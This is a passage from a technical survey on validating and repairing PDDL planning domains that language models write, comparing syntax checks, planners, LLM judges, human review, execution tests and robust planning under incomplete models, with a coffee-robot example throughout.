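Each check compares a generated domain with something different, so no single check finds every kind of error. A syntax validator checks it against the grammar of PDDL, a reviewer checks it against what they know about the task, and a trial run checks it against the real kitchen. The table lists the main checks, with examples from the coffee domain.

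| Check | Compares the domain with | An error it can find | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax validator | PDDL's grammar and the domain's own declarations | `(open ?p)`, where `?p` is a pod | `pick-up-pod` doesn't require an open drawer |
| Reachability analysis | One initial state and goal | No operator makes `(open ?d)` true | `place-pod` requires an empty hand |
| Planner | One initial state and goal | `place-pod` requires an empty hand | `pick-up-pod` doesn't require an open drawer |
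| Reference domain | A domain that people trust | `pick-up-pod` doesn't require an open drawer | An omission that both domains share |
| Language model as judge | The task description and the model's general knowledge | Any of the above, in principle | More than half of the faulty domains in one test |
| Human review | The reviewer's knowledge of the task | The goal is `(holding pod1)` | A condition the reviewer doesn't think of |
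| Execution | The environment | `pick-up-pod` doesn't require an open drawer | The goal is `(holding pod1)` |

### Syntax, types and reachability

Error messages from a syntax validator such as VAL help a language model correct some kinds of errors more than others. In TEXT2WORLD, Hu and colleagues found that misplaced brackets and undefined constants became rarer with each retry, while undefined types and domain names persisted.

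Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, added checks that go beyond syntax. GPT-4 wrote the domain and problem together in JSON, a data format far more common than PDDL in its training text. A program then looked for 15 kinds of inconsistency and sent each one back to GPT-4 with an explanation and a suggested repair. When no errors remained, the program converted the result to PDDL.

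Most of the errors were in declarations. Wrong types, undeclared parameters and wrong parameters made up 78% of the total. Only two of the 15 checks compare the operators with the problem. One flags initial facts that no operator requires, and the other flags goal facts that no operator adds. Together they found 1.6% of the errors.

These two checks can still expose serious mistakes. If `place-pod` left out `(slot-empty ?m)`, no operator would need the initial fact `(slot-empty machine1)`, so the program would flag that fact. But the program suggests either adding the fact to a precondition or removing it from the initial state, and removing it clears the warning without correcting the operator. The same choice is riskier for a goal, because removing a goal fact also changes the robot's task if the goal defines the reward. For example, if the user wants coffee and a closed drawer but no operator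 closes drawers, GPT-4 could follow the program's advice by writing the missing operator or by dropping `(closed drawer1)` from the goal.

Reachability analysis checks whether the operators' effects can satisfy one another's preconditions. It starts with the initial facts, applies every operator whose preconditions are met, adds the new facts and repeats. If `open-drawer` lacks the effect `(open ?d)`, the analysis shows that `pick-up-pod` can never apply and identifies the missing fact. The usual fast version ignores delete effects, so it misses some dead ends. For example, when `place-pod` requires an empty hand, this version still counts the hand as empty after the robot picks up the pod, so it reports no error, and a full planner is needed to discover that no plan exists.

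Smirnov and colleagues also report any operators that the plan doesn't use. An unused operator can point to a missing precondition, which their other checks mostly miss. In the coffee domain without `(open ?d)`, the two-step plan doesn't use `open-drawer`, which suggests that some other operator should depend on it.

The system was run five times on each of five tasks, including Gripper, in which a robot carries objects between rooms, and Tyreworld, in which it changes a wheel.

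| | Gripper | Pizza | Logistics | Household | Tyreworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors in first draft | 11 | 33 | 41 | 23 | 119 |
| Average rounds of correction | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Runs where the goal was unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Operators used in the plan | 100% | 48% | 50% | 82% | 33% |

Every pizza and Logistics run produced a plan, but the plans used only about half of the operators. Smirnov and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 omitting dependencies between actions. A plan may also not need every operator, since a package that stays in one city doesn't need a plane. A person has to decide which explanation applies. The paper treats the factual correctness of the domains as out of scope.

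### Repairs that satisfy a planner

When a planner finds no plan, something in the domain or problem is too strict, but there are usually several ways to loosen it. Suppose again that `place-pod` requires an empty hand. Deleting that precondition restores the plan. Deleting the effect `(not (hand-empty))` from `pick-up-pod` also restores it, but then the robot can hold any number of pods at once. Adding `(loaded pod1 machine1)` to the initial state works too, but only because the coffee task is then complete from the start.

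Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, studied how to choose among such repairs. They call an edited planning model "sound" if it passes the required test, such as having a plan. A search program can find sound edits but has no reason to prefer one over another. Caglar and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate how likely each edit is, given the original model and the reason for changing it. They tried three arrangements:

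- The language model proposes the repair by itself, with no guarantee that it is sound.
- A search program collects sound repairs, and the language model picks the most likely.
- The language model ranks up to 20 likely edits, and a search program looks for a sound combination, preferring edits near the top of the list.

In the last arrangement, each edit costs more than all the higher-ranked edits combined. If the costs are 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, the program chooses the top three edits, which total 7, over the fourth alone, which costs 8. Caglar and colleagues also considered having the language model guide every step of the search, but this was too expensive.

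They call their results promising but limit their hopes to everyday activities that people write about online. They don't expect a language model to know which repair is likely for the inner workings of a Mars rover.

The same methods can start from a plan that should work but that the planning model rejects, and edit the model until it accepts the plan. This is another way to find rules that are too strict. To expose the missing `(open ?d)`, somebody would have to supply a plan that should fail, such as taking the pod from a closed drawer, and notice that the model accepts it.

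A planner can also succeed only because the goal is already true at the start. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026), which generates domains from a demonstration of a robot task, checks for this by rejecting any plan with no steps. An agent rewarded for reaching such a goal would get the reward without doing anything.

### Reference domains and language models as judges

Equivalence tests and F1 scores can expose a missing precondition because they compare the generated domain with a reference domain. They are useful for evaluating methods, but not for checking a domain for a new machine, because a developer who already had a correct domain wouldn't need to generate one. The reference domain can also contain the same mistake as the generated one, as probably happened with Ada's operators for heating and cooling.

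A language model can review a new domain without a reference domain for comparison. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2025 on domains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the judge, which the paper calls only "the LLM", each domain with its English description. They prompted it to look for semantic errors and gave examples, including a missing precondition. Human annotators evaluated the same domains independently.

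The judge was right 55% of the time. Of the domains it flagged as faulty, 56.2% had an error, and it found 45% of all the faulty domains. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

All these figures fit a set of 40 domains, half of them faulty, in which the judge found 9 of the 20 faulty domains and wrongly rejected 7 of the 20 good ones. If a developer kept only the domains this judge accepted, 11 of the remaining 24 would be faulty. The share of faulty domains would fall only from 50% to 46%, and the developer would lose about a third of the good ones.

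This preliminary experiment used models that are now old, so a current judge's accuracy could be quite different. More recent systems also give the model the easier task of judging a plan, as with the comments on plans that helped PDDLCoder (2026) with Ring and Peg. A language model may detect a missing precondition more easily when a plan has a robot taking a pod from a closed drawer than when the precondition is simply absent from the domain's text.

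Kamale and Berenson use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to compare the initial state in the problem file with the first image of the demonstration, and the plan with the task description. They regard the second comparison as a proxy, because without an expert it is hard to verify that the PDDL and the demonstration describe the same task. Their system, PDDL-ART, succeeded in 93.3% of trials on simulated engine maintenance and household tasks, compared with 78.3% for a vision-language model that planned directly. PDDL-ART also uses a planner, the plan validator VAL and trial runs, so its success rate can't be credited to the model's comparisons alone.

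### What people had to correct

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, the group behind ASGRL, give the most detailed account of human review in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write operators for 41 actions in three domains. Each prompt described one action and listed the predicates defined so far. The list began empty, and GPT-4 had to explain each new predicate in English. After the last action, GPT-4 went through the actions again with the full list, because a predicate invented for one action can reveal a condition that an earlier action needs. For example, GPT-4 may not consider that furniture can be closed until it writes the operator for opening it.

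Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction the domains needed. The table shows the number of corrections, along with the number of parameters and literals in the corrected domains. A literal is a predicate or its negation in a precondition or effect.

| Domain | Operators | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218 or more |
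| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94 or more |

Of GPT-4's 59 errors, 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects, and people had to find them. The other three were syntax errors, two of them in Household, where VAL could report that an argument had the wrong type. GPT-4 made more syntax errors than this count shows, because simple scripts had already found many and sent them back for correction. The most common of these was listing an existing predicate as new.

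This partly explains why Smirnov and colleagues counted an average of 119 errors in their first drafts of Tyreworld, compared with 4 for Guan and colleagues. Guan and colleagues also supplied the object types and a description of every action, while Smirnov and colleagues had GPT-4 develop the whole domain from a short goal.

GPT-4 made about one error for every 5 parameters and literals in Household, but only one for every 27 in the other two domains, Logistics and Tyreworld, which are established planning domains it had probably seen in training. Household was also harder because Guan and colleagues gave the robot a single arm and strict physical limits. Some errors came from poor spatial reasoning. The operator for picking up an object did not account for anything stacked on top of it, even though the necessary predicates were available. The blender operator both added and deleted the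 fact that the food was in its container.

The reviewers described each error in plain English, such as "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed". GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. Reviewers had to repeat one request, and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error while fixing an old one. GPT-3.5 failed to correct all of the same errors and sometimes added others.

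The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could apply corrections, but not that ordinary users could find the errors. Guan and colleagues intend for users to read an English translation of each operator, and they acknowledge that people may not notice a missing constraint until they see a bad plan. They suggest a procedure for each kind of failure:

- If the planner finds no plan, the user writes one that should work. VAL then finds the first step whose preconditions aren't met, and the user checks the operators up to that point.
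- If a plan fails or the user rejects it, the user looks for missing preconditions or effects in the failed step and those before it.

The first procedure could expose an error in GPT-4's operator for slicing food. The operator required the food to be on a cutting board and on a piece of furniture at the same time, which the robot can never achieve in this domain.

With the corrected domains, the planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of Household tasks and all Logistics tasks. All the failures came from mistakes in translating the goal. These figures seem to measure success within the corrected domain, so they wouldn't reveal an error that the reviewers had missed. Some valid plans were also odd. One needlessly put a knife on a toaster, which nothing in the domain ruled out.

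Human correction appears to have been essential. Kienle, Arenz and colleagues (2025) repeated the method without it in *LODGE*, using the newer and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. They fixed the syntax and translated the goals by hand, but the planner still solved none of 45 tasks. Many of the domains had separate predicates for the same property, such as `appliance-on` and `appliance-off`, and their operators often updated only one.

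Guan and colleagues suggest that an engineer could use the generated preconditions and effects to set up a training environment for a robot's skills. If the engineer did this before the review, the training environment would contain the errors.

### Testing candidate domains with random walks

Testing in an environment can replace some of the reviewers' work. Kienle and colleagues describe a method by Mahdavi and colleagues (2024) in which a language model writes several candidate domains. The system tests each domain's plans in the environment and keeps the domain that performs best.

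Exploration walks, which are random sequences of actions, are one way to score a candidate domain. The test should run walks from the generated domain in the environment, and walks from the environment in the generated domain. The table shows the results for two faulty coffee domains, using walks of up to three steps.

| Error | Domain's walks that work in the kitchen | Kitchen's three-step walk allowed by the domain? |
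|---|---|---|
| `pick-up-pod` doesn't require an open drawer | Half | Yes |
| `place-pod` requires an empty hand | All | No |

In the first domain, half of random walks start by opening the drawer, and the other half start by reaching into it while it is closed. Only the walks that start by opening it work in the kitchen. Everything the second domain allows is possible in the kitchen, so a score based only on its own walks would be perfect, even though the domain never allows the robot to place the pod.

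Walks also have to be long enough to expose errors. For example, if `pick-up-pod` doesn't delete `(in ?p ?d)`, every walk of up to three steps matches the kitchen. The error appears only at the fourth step, when the domain lets the robot take the same pod out of the drawer again.

A score like this can rank candidate domains, but it doesn't show which line is faulty. To repair a domain, a system has to work out why a particular action failed.

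### PSALM-V: updating beliefs after each failure

Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, developed a system that learns operators by acting in environments it sees through images. People supply the names of the actions, the object types and the predicates. The system, which mainly uses GPT-4o, then works as follows:

1. It writes the initial state from images and the goal from the instruction.
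2. It proposes a plan and checks the first five actions against its current operators, replacing any that they forbid.
3. The agent carries out the plan until an action fails or the plan ends.
4. After a failed action, GPT-4o decides whether the description of the state was wrong. If so, it corrects the description and returns to step 2. Otherwise, it guesses which precondition wasn't met.
5. GPT-4o predicts new preconditions and effects for all the operators, and the system updates its belief in each one.
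6. The system builds a domain from these beliefs and gives it to Fast Downward. If the resulting plan reaches the goal, learning ends. If not, the process returns to step 2.

The belief p in a condition is the probability that the system includes it in the next domain. It starts at 1 when GPT-4o first predicts the condition without also predicting its opposite. After that, the update is

p′ = 0.8p + 0.2 · [predicted] − 0.14 · [opposite predicted],

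where each bracket is 1 if GPT-4o made that prediction and 0 otherwise. The paper prints a minimum of this value and 0, which would prevent any belief from being positive, so it must mean a maximum.

A single wrong guess doesn't erase what the system has learned. Suppose GPT-4o first predicts that `pick-up-pod` requires `(open ?d)`, which sets the belief in that condition to 1. The belief falls to 0.8 if the second prediction omits the condition, then to 0.5 if the third requires a drawer that is *not* open. It rises to 0.6 if the fourth matches the first.

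Zhu and colleagues compared the learned domains with correct ones in ALFRED and two games. The table compares the ALFRED results with those for domains that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote in one attempt.

| Source of the domain | F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7, one attempt | 76 | 0% |
| PSALM-V | 91 | 74% |

The domains written in one attempt look mostly right by F1 score, but planning with them solved none of the tasks. Claude 3.7 completed 37% of the tasks when it planned directly, so it did better without a domain than with its own uncorrected one. PSALM-V recovered the domain exactly in both games.

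Correctly identifying the cause of a failure was critical. If a misread image leads the system to attribute a failure to a correct operator, the repair adds an error to the domain. When the system no longer checked whether the state description was at fault, the F1 score on ALFRED fell from 91 to 65. In another test, on a tenth of the ALFRED tasks, Zhu and colleagues kept this check but used Qwen-2.5-72B, a weaker open model, to perform it, and the score fell from 83 to 34.

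On a real robot arm, PSALM-V recovered all four Blocksworld operators after an average of 9.3 actions, even though the arm sometimes stacked the wrong block. A separate check compared images from before and after each action to see whether the arm had carried out the planned action.

### LODGE: comparing predicted and observed effects

Kienle and colleagues give their system, LODGE, more information about the environment: a simulator, a library of skills the robot can already perform, and a set of predicates with a classifier for each. The language model first writes a domain with a few high-level actions, then breaks each action down until every step matches a single skill.

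Before each skill runs in the simulator, LODGE checks that the written preconditions are true. Afterwards, it checks that the skill ran without an error and that the observed changes match the written effects exactly. This comparison is stricter than a reward for achieving an operator's effects because it also catches unlisted changes. In one of the paper's examples, the grasp is the only listed effect of the operator for picking up an object, but running it also closes the gripper and opens a drawer. LODGE then has the language model add these effects.

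When a check fails, a language model attributes the fault to either an operator or the choice of skill and suggests a correction. LODGE can revise its plan up to 20 times per task. The table shows the average number of errors per Household task for LODGE and for the method of Guan and colleagues without human review.

| Language model | Method | Missing definitions | Precondition errors | Effect errors |
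|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Guan and colleagues | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LODGE | 6.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Guan and colleagues | 3.8 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | LODGE | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

LODGE had far fewer wrong preconditions and effects, but with GPT-4o-mini it was missing almost as many predicates and operators. Kienle and colleagues explain that planning often fails early, before the system has added the operators for later steps.

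With GPT-4.1-mini, LODGE solved 20 of 21 Logistics tasks and 13 of 24 Household tasks. A language model that planned without a domain but received the same simulator feedback solved 17 Logistics tasks and 13 Household tasks. The learned domain didn't increase the number of Household tasks solved, although LODGE can reuse a domain for later tasks.

Kienle and colleagues also found that a good planner can make a faulty domain more harmful. GPT-4.1-mini solved 15 Logistics tasks when its prompt included plans from a classical planner, and 20 when it didn't. A planner will use any shortcut the domain allows, even an impossible one such as taking something from a closed drawer. A language model is less likely to include such a step in its plan. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did better with the planner's plans, because its own were worse.

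### What execution can't find

A trial run tests only the conditions the agent encounters. If the drawer is open in every trial, omitting the precondition `(open ?d)` causes no failures. PSALM-V stops learning once a plan reaches the goal. Its average F1 score in ALFRED was 91, so some errors remained.

Unnecessary preconditions are particularly hard to find by executing plans from the generated domain. If the domain wrongly requires the lamp to be on for `pick-up-pod`, only trying the action with the lamp off would reveal the error, and no plan from that domain does this. Walks made of actions the environment allows, whether or not the domain permits them, would reveal it. PSALM-V may also find it if it happens to generate a domain without the precondition.

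Some skills run without an error even when they accomplish nothing. In Kienle and colleagues' lamp-assembly task, the robot's basic movements run in almost any state, so a gripper can close on empty air, for example. Testing only whether a plan runs would miss such mistakes, so LODGE has to compare the expected and observed effects.

Checking a domain by carrying out actions also requires that failures be safe. In ALFRED, PSALM-V reset the environment 24 times and carried out 158 actions on average before it finished learning. A simulator can restore a broken cup at each reset, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. The real-robot tests needed no resets, but they involved only a few blocks on a table, where a mistake does little damage.

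Comparing effects works only for predicates the system can observe. LODGE lets the language model invent predicates but has no classifiers for them, so it assumes they are correct and relies on the language model to detect mistakes. PSALM-V can't invent predicates. Some facts also can't be seen in a single image. For example, an engine may look the same before and after an oil change. PDDL-ART therefore lets its model use tools to measure distances and keep track of what was true earlier.

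Execution can at least show that something is wrong if a missing predicate affects whether an action works. For example, if someone locks a drawer only on some days, `open-drawer` succeeds on one day and fails on another from the same symbolic state. In a simulator without randomness, this would prove that the domain lacks a predicate.

If a sharp tug on the drawer breaks a cup, the effects LODGE detects would still match the expected effects. It would miss the damage unless one of its classifiers recognised broken cups.

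Execution doesn't test the goal either. PSALM-V writes the goal once and never revises it. If that goal is mistakenly `(holding pod1)`, every action can still work as described, so the error remains until someone compares the goal with the user's request.

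## Do generated domains solve the incomplete-model problem or move it?

Planning researchers worked on incomplete domains long before language models could write domains. In one approach, the domain's author marks the parts that might be wrong, and the planner searches for plans that will probably work anyway. A domain written by a language model usually has no such marks, so a planner treats every line as certain.

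### Planning with known gaps

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives each operator a list of possible preconditions and effects alongside its definite ones. Each possible precondition or effect has a weight, which is the domain writer's estimate of the probability that it is real and defaults to 1/2. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so the domain writer lists "the ball is light" as a possible precondition for picking up a ball. If the fault is real, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, so trying again doesn't help.

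A domain with K possible conditions has 2ᴷ completions. Each completion is an ordinary domain that includes some of the possible conditions and leaves out the rest. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it works:

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completions Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

If the conditions are independent, Pr(Dᵢ) is the product of w for every condition that Dᵢ includes and 1 − w for every condition it leaves out.

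Suppose the coffee machine is off, the lamp is on, and the author of the coffee domain has three doubts:

- `place-pod` may require the machine to be on.
- `pick-up-pod` may require the lamp to be on.
- `open-drawer` may delete `(hand-empty)`, because the gripper may still be holding the handle.

These give eight completions. The lamp is already on, so that doubt makes no difference to the usual three-step plan. The other two do.

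| Machine must be on | Hand stays on the handle | Completions | Three-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | Works |
| Yes | No | 2 | Fails at `place-pod` |
| No | Yes | 2 | Fails at `pick-up-pod` |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Fails at `pick-up-pod` |

With equal weights, the plan's robustness is 2/8, or 0.25. If the author is 90% sure that the machine must be on, the robustness falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

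A planner can often make a plan more robust by adding steps. Suppose the domain also has an operator for switching on the machine and one for letting go, which applies only when the hand is full. A plan that switches on the machine, and lets go after opening the drawer, works in all eight completions. This is because Nguyen and colleagues change the STRIPS rule so that an operator whose preconditions don't hold leaves the state as it was. Under the ordinary rule, letting go with an empty hand would invalidate the plan in half of the completions. The change is reasonable for an empty hand, but less so for a locked drawer, which a robot might break by pulling. Extra steps also take time, so Nguyen and colleagues consider looking for the most robust plan within a cost limit.

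Now suppose a language model writes the domain and leaves out all three conditions. K is 0, there is only one completion, and the three-step plan has a robustness of 1. The kitchen is no safer than before, but the planner no longer has the information to detect the risk. Standard PDDL has no notation for a possible precondition, so the language model has to either include each condition or leave it out, however uncertain the condition is.

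### Gaps that nobody has marked

The theory assumes that the real domain is one of the completions. That assumption fails if the domain's author never thought of a relevant condition. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) calls this the difference between "known unknowns and unknown unknowns". In its example, a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer should first apply a coolant to hot ones, but its domain has no predicate for temperature, so hot and cold objects look the same to it.

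The method uses demonstrations to find what the robot's domain is missing. In one, a person applies the coolant and then delivers the object. In the robot's domain, applying the coolant is a wasted step. The method assumes that people don't waste steps, so it takes the extra step to mean that the domain is incomplete. It then searches for domains that explain the demonstration with as few new predicates and changes as possible. Without that preference, there would be infinitely many candidates, because it is always possible to add predicates that do nothing. Finally, it looks for a plan that works in as many of the candidates as possible.

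Demonstrations can reveal conditions that trial runs miss. In another of the paper's examples, a packing robot has no predicate for fragile items, so it stacks things on top of them. The stacking itself succeeds, but a person who opens a second box while the first still has room to stack gives the robot evidence of a reason not to stack. A person who moves the cup off the cabinet before opening the drawer would give similar evidence.

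The person has to demonstrate the relevant situation, though. If every object in the demonstrations had already cooled, the person wouldn't apply coolant and the robot would learn nothing about temperature.

### What people still supply

Language models now do much of the work of writing operators. The table shows who or what supplies the other parts in four of the systems described earlier.

| System | Predicates | Abstraction map α | Goal | Reward for learning | Corrections |
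|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | People | People | Language model translates the instruction, environment checks the result | Environment's goal check | Trials in the simulator |
| Lu and colleagues | People, in the existing domain | True state of the simulator | People, in the problem file | People write the rule, language models write the effects and shaping code | Vote among five answers, planner, competing reward functions |
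| BLADE | People choose the names | Classifiers trained on recordings that the operators label | Language model translates the instruction | None, because it imitates recordings | Recordings made by people |
| PSALM-V | People | GPT-4o interprets images | Language model translates the instruction | None | Failed actions, which GPT-4o diagnoses |

In all four systems, people choose the predicates, which limits what every other part can express. For example, Ada's goal check is independent of the language model, so it can expose a mistranslated instruction. But Wong and colleagues define the hidden goals using the same predicates as the operators. If no predicate records whether a cup is broken, the check can't reject a task because the robot broke one.

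The other large job left to people is building the abstraction map. This takes little work in a simulator, where Ada and the system by Lu and colleagues ran. BLADE learned its map, and mistakes in that map caused many of its failures with the blocked door.

Corrections can also require expert knowledge. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) improves a generated domain by searching through revisions of it. The feedback that guides the search comes from planning problems, plans that solve them, and their landmarks, all supplied along with the description. For a new coffee machine, somebody who understands it would have to provide the plans.

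Generated domains move much of the incomplete-model problem rather than solving it. An expert no longer has to write every operator, but people still have to decide which facts matter, how to detect them and what counts as success. Researchers disagree about how much of this work could eventually be automated.

### The case for outside critics

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models shouldn't be the final check on a plan or a domain. They divide planning into two parts: knowing what each action requires and changes, and combining actions so that they don't interfere with one another. In their view, language models are a rich but unreliable source of knowledge about actions and can't be trusted to combine them.

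LLM-Modulo is a proposed framework in which a language model suggests plans, and separate programs check them and return criticisms until a plan passes. The language model also helps experts draft the domain that the checking programs use. People review and correct this domain, but don't have to take part in the planning that follows.

Much of the evidence that language models can't plan comes from models that are now old. GPT-4 produced a working plan about 12% of the time across a set of planning problems. Claude 3 Opus, the best of six models in Blocksworld, solved 59% of problems, but none of the six solved more than 4.3% when the names were disguised. Letting GPT-4 check its own answers to graph-colouring problems made its results worse, because it rejected correct answers. By 2026, DeepSeek v4 Flash could solve most of PDDLCoder's test problems by planning directly, which makes the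 claim that language models can't plan much weaker.

The argument for outside critics doesn't depend on that claim. If neither the task description nor the training text says whether a particular coffee machine accepts a pod while it is off, better reasoning won't reliably supply the answer, and somebody has to check the manual or try the machine.

However, LLM-Modulo can guarantee only that a plan is correct according to the domain, so the guarantee depends on how well humans have reviewed that domain. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their approach to older expert systems, with the language model in place of the "knowledge engineer". For this they cite the study in which graduate students corrected GPT-4's domains, so the review still required people who knew PDDL.

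### The case for rough models and interaction

The alternative is to start with a rough domain and correct it using the agent's experience. ASGRL and DECKARD both learned tasks despite serious errors in their symbolic models. SCALAR corrects its domain during training. PDDLCoder's results suggest that newer language models also write better first drafts.

The improvement may be uneven. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and found that a model among the best on one PDDL task could be among the worst on another. So a model's skill at writing operators is weak evidence that it will write the right goal.

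*Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) shows how an agent can update a symbolic model while it learns navigation tasks. The method doesn't use a language model. A planner chooses the next sub-goal, a neural policy tries to reach it, and the result updates the planner's map. Because the map records what this policy can do, it can mark a route as blocked even if a more skilled robot could get through. The agent needed less experience than agents that had to build a complete map before planning.

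Panda and colleagues also describe an agent that begins with a set of possible worlds and discards those that contradict its observations. The eight completions of the coffee domain could serve as such a set. If the robot opens the drawer and finds its hand empty, it can discard the four completions in which the hand stays on the handle. The robustness of the original plan then rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

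This method, like the theory of Nguyen and colleagues, assumes that the real world is in the set. In the coffee example, the robot could sometimes detect that it isn't. If the drawer is locked, pulling it fails in the kitchen but succeeds in all eight completions, so the robot would have to discard them all. But if the pull knocks over a cup, the robot has no reason to discard any of them, because none of them includes cups.

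Tracking many possible worlds also takes a lot of computation. Seven independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 128 worlds. Panda and colleagues estimate that a complete search tree for 128 worlds and eight actions has more than 100 million nodes, so their algorithm expands only the most promising branches.

### Recovering doubt by sampling

A developer could get a set of possible worlds by having a language model write the domain several times. Tantakoun and colleagues observe that current methods generate only one domain, which may miss constraints that people expect, and they recommend generating several. They cite Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), who use several language models to write candidate operators and another model to measure how closely each matches the description.

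Most systems that generate several candidates keep only one. Lu and colleagues, for example, take the most common of five proposed operators. A 3–2 vote then leads to the same domain as a 5–0 vote, although it should leave much more doubt.

Keeping the rejected candidates would preserve that doubt. Suppose a language model writes the coffee domain ten times. Six versions require the machine to be on, and three have `open-drawer` delete `(hand-empty)`. The three-step plan fails under either condition, so if the two are independent, its robustness is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Running the plan in all ten domains and counting successes would not require assuming independence.

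A reinforcement learning agent could also use the candidate domains. Each domain gives a potential V based on the number of plan steps left. The average of these potentials is also a function of the state, so shaping with it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Suppose seven of ten domains correctly require an open drawer for `pick-up-pod`, and three omit this precondition. The average potential is −2.7 at the start and −2 once the drawer is open. With γ = 0.9, opening the drawer earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2.7 = 0.9. A correct domain alone would give 1.2 and a faulty one 0.2, so the agent still gets most of the reward that a correct domain would provide.

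Disagreement can also show the agent what to test. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents a system called OHCAM, which keeps several hypotheses about how actions work. It chooses actions whose results should best distinguish between them. If ten equally likely domains each predict that an action will either succeed or fail, the result is worth:

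- 1 bit of information if they split five to five;
- 0.47 bits if they split nine to one;
- nothing if they all agree.

An agent that follows this rule will check whether the coffee machine has to be on, but it won't test an assumption that all ten domains share, even if that assumption is false.

*D-World* (2026), a robot system, can similarly try a proposed action in several simulated copies of the robot's surroundings, each with different parameters. If the results disagree, the robot has reason to gather information before it does anything sensitive. Agreement shows only that the action tolerates the variations tested, and an untested variation could still change the result.

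The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two ways to use disagreement among learned simulators. One method rewards an agent for exploring where the simulators disagree, and the other reduces its reward there so that it stays where their predictions are more reliable. A coffee robot could use the first in a padded test kitchen and the second in someone's home.

Learned simulators tend to disagree where they have little data, but several domains from one language model can agree because they all leave out the same thing. If the model omits the drawer's lock 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent samples will include it, but sampling more domains won't help if the model always omits it. Using different models may reveal more omissions, although they learn from much of the same text, which often leaves out what people take for granted.

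If the samples disagree about the goal, only the user can say what was intended, but the disagreement shows the developer what to ask. For example, if six of ten generated goals require a closed drawer, the developer can ask the user whether the drawer must be closed.

No published study appears to have tested the whole approach of sampling PDDL domains from a language model, turning their disagreements into weights, and training an agent with them. The individual parts exist, but it is not yet known whether the samples differ in the right places.

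### Inventing the missing predicates

If people have to supply all the predicates, neither sampling nor trial runs can add one they left out. Some newer systems therefore invent predicates.

*UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to extract small domains from 12,393 videos of robots handling objects, then combines them into one domain with 3,137 operators and 2,875 predicates. The combined domain contains different names for the same thing, so the system selects the parts relevant to a type of task and merges the duplicates.

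To check each small domain, a language model writes five test problems from the predicates alone, so it can't adapt the problems to faulty operators. The domain passes if a planner solves at least three and another language model finds nothing physically wrong with the plan for the hardest one solved. The final domains outperformed other methods on 100 real-world tasks, with success rates up to 58% higher than the strongest alternative.

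These checks don't involve trying the operators on a robot. Ye and colleagues argue that feedback from the environment is too slow, costly and noisy to use at scale. The merging step may also spread mistakes, because a merged operator keeps all the preconditions and effects of both originals. Merging can supply a condition that one video didn't show, but it also keeps any false condition from either original.

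New predicates can also cause errors in the goal. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025) used language models to infer the types, predicates and actions for seven standard domains. All seven domains ran, but in Tyreworld the models added extra predicates that led to goals with unnecessary requirements. If a model invented a predicate for a closed lid, a coffee robot might be rewarded only if it also shut the lid, even if the user didn't care.

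*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) instead has a robot invent predicates from its own failures. The system, ReSYNC, starts with skills and operators that work for simple tasks. In one example, the robot can pick up a hammer but has no predicate for a closed drawer, so it fails when the hammer is inside one.

ReSYNC first uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery skill. The robot succeeds if it reaches a state from which its existing plan can achieve the original goal. In this case, it has to pull the drawer open. The system then looks for a predicate that explains why the recovery worked. Both "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" would explain it, so ReSYNC tells them apart by creating simulated situations in which the drawer is open but empty. It trains a classifier for the new predicate and adds the predicate to the preconditions of the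 existing skills.

The planner can then have the robot open a drawer before a failure occurs, including when the robot needs to put something away. It can also infer that the robot must first put down whatever it is holding. Across four simulated environments, ReSYNC solved an average of 70% of tasks that combined objects and obstacles in ways absent from training. This is good evidence that interaction can fill gaps in the vocabulary as well as in the operators.

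People still provided the initial skills and predicates, the goals, a resettable simulator, a series of training tasks designed to cause useful failures, and a way to detect failures, such as collisions in the simulator. The robot learned about open drawers because a closed one kept it from reaching the hammer. It would learn to keep a cup upright only if someone had already defined a fallen cup as a failure.
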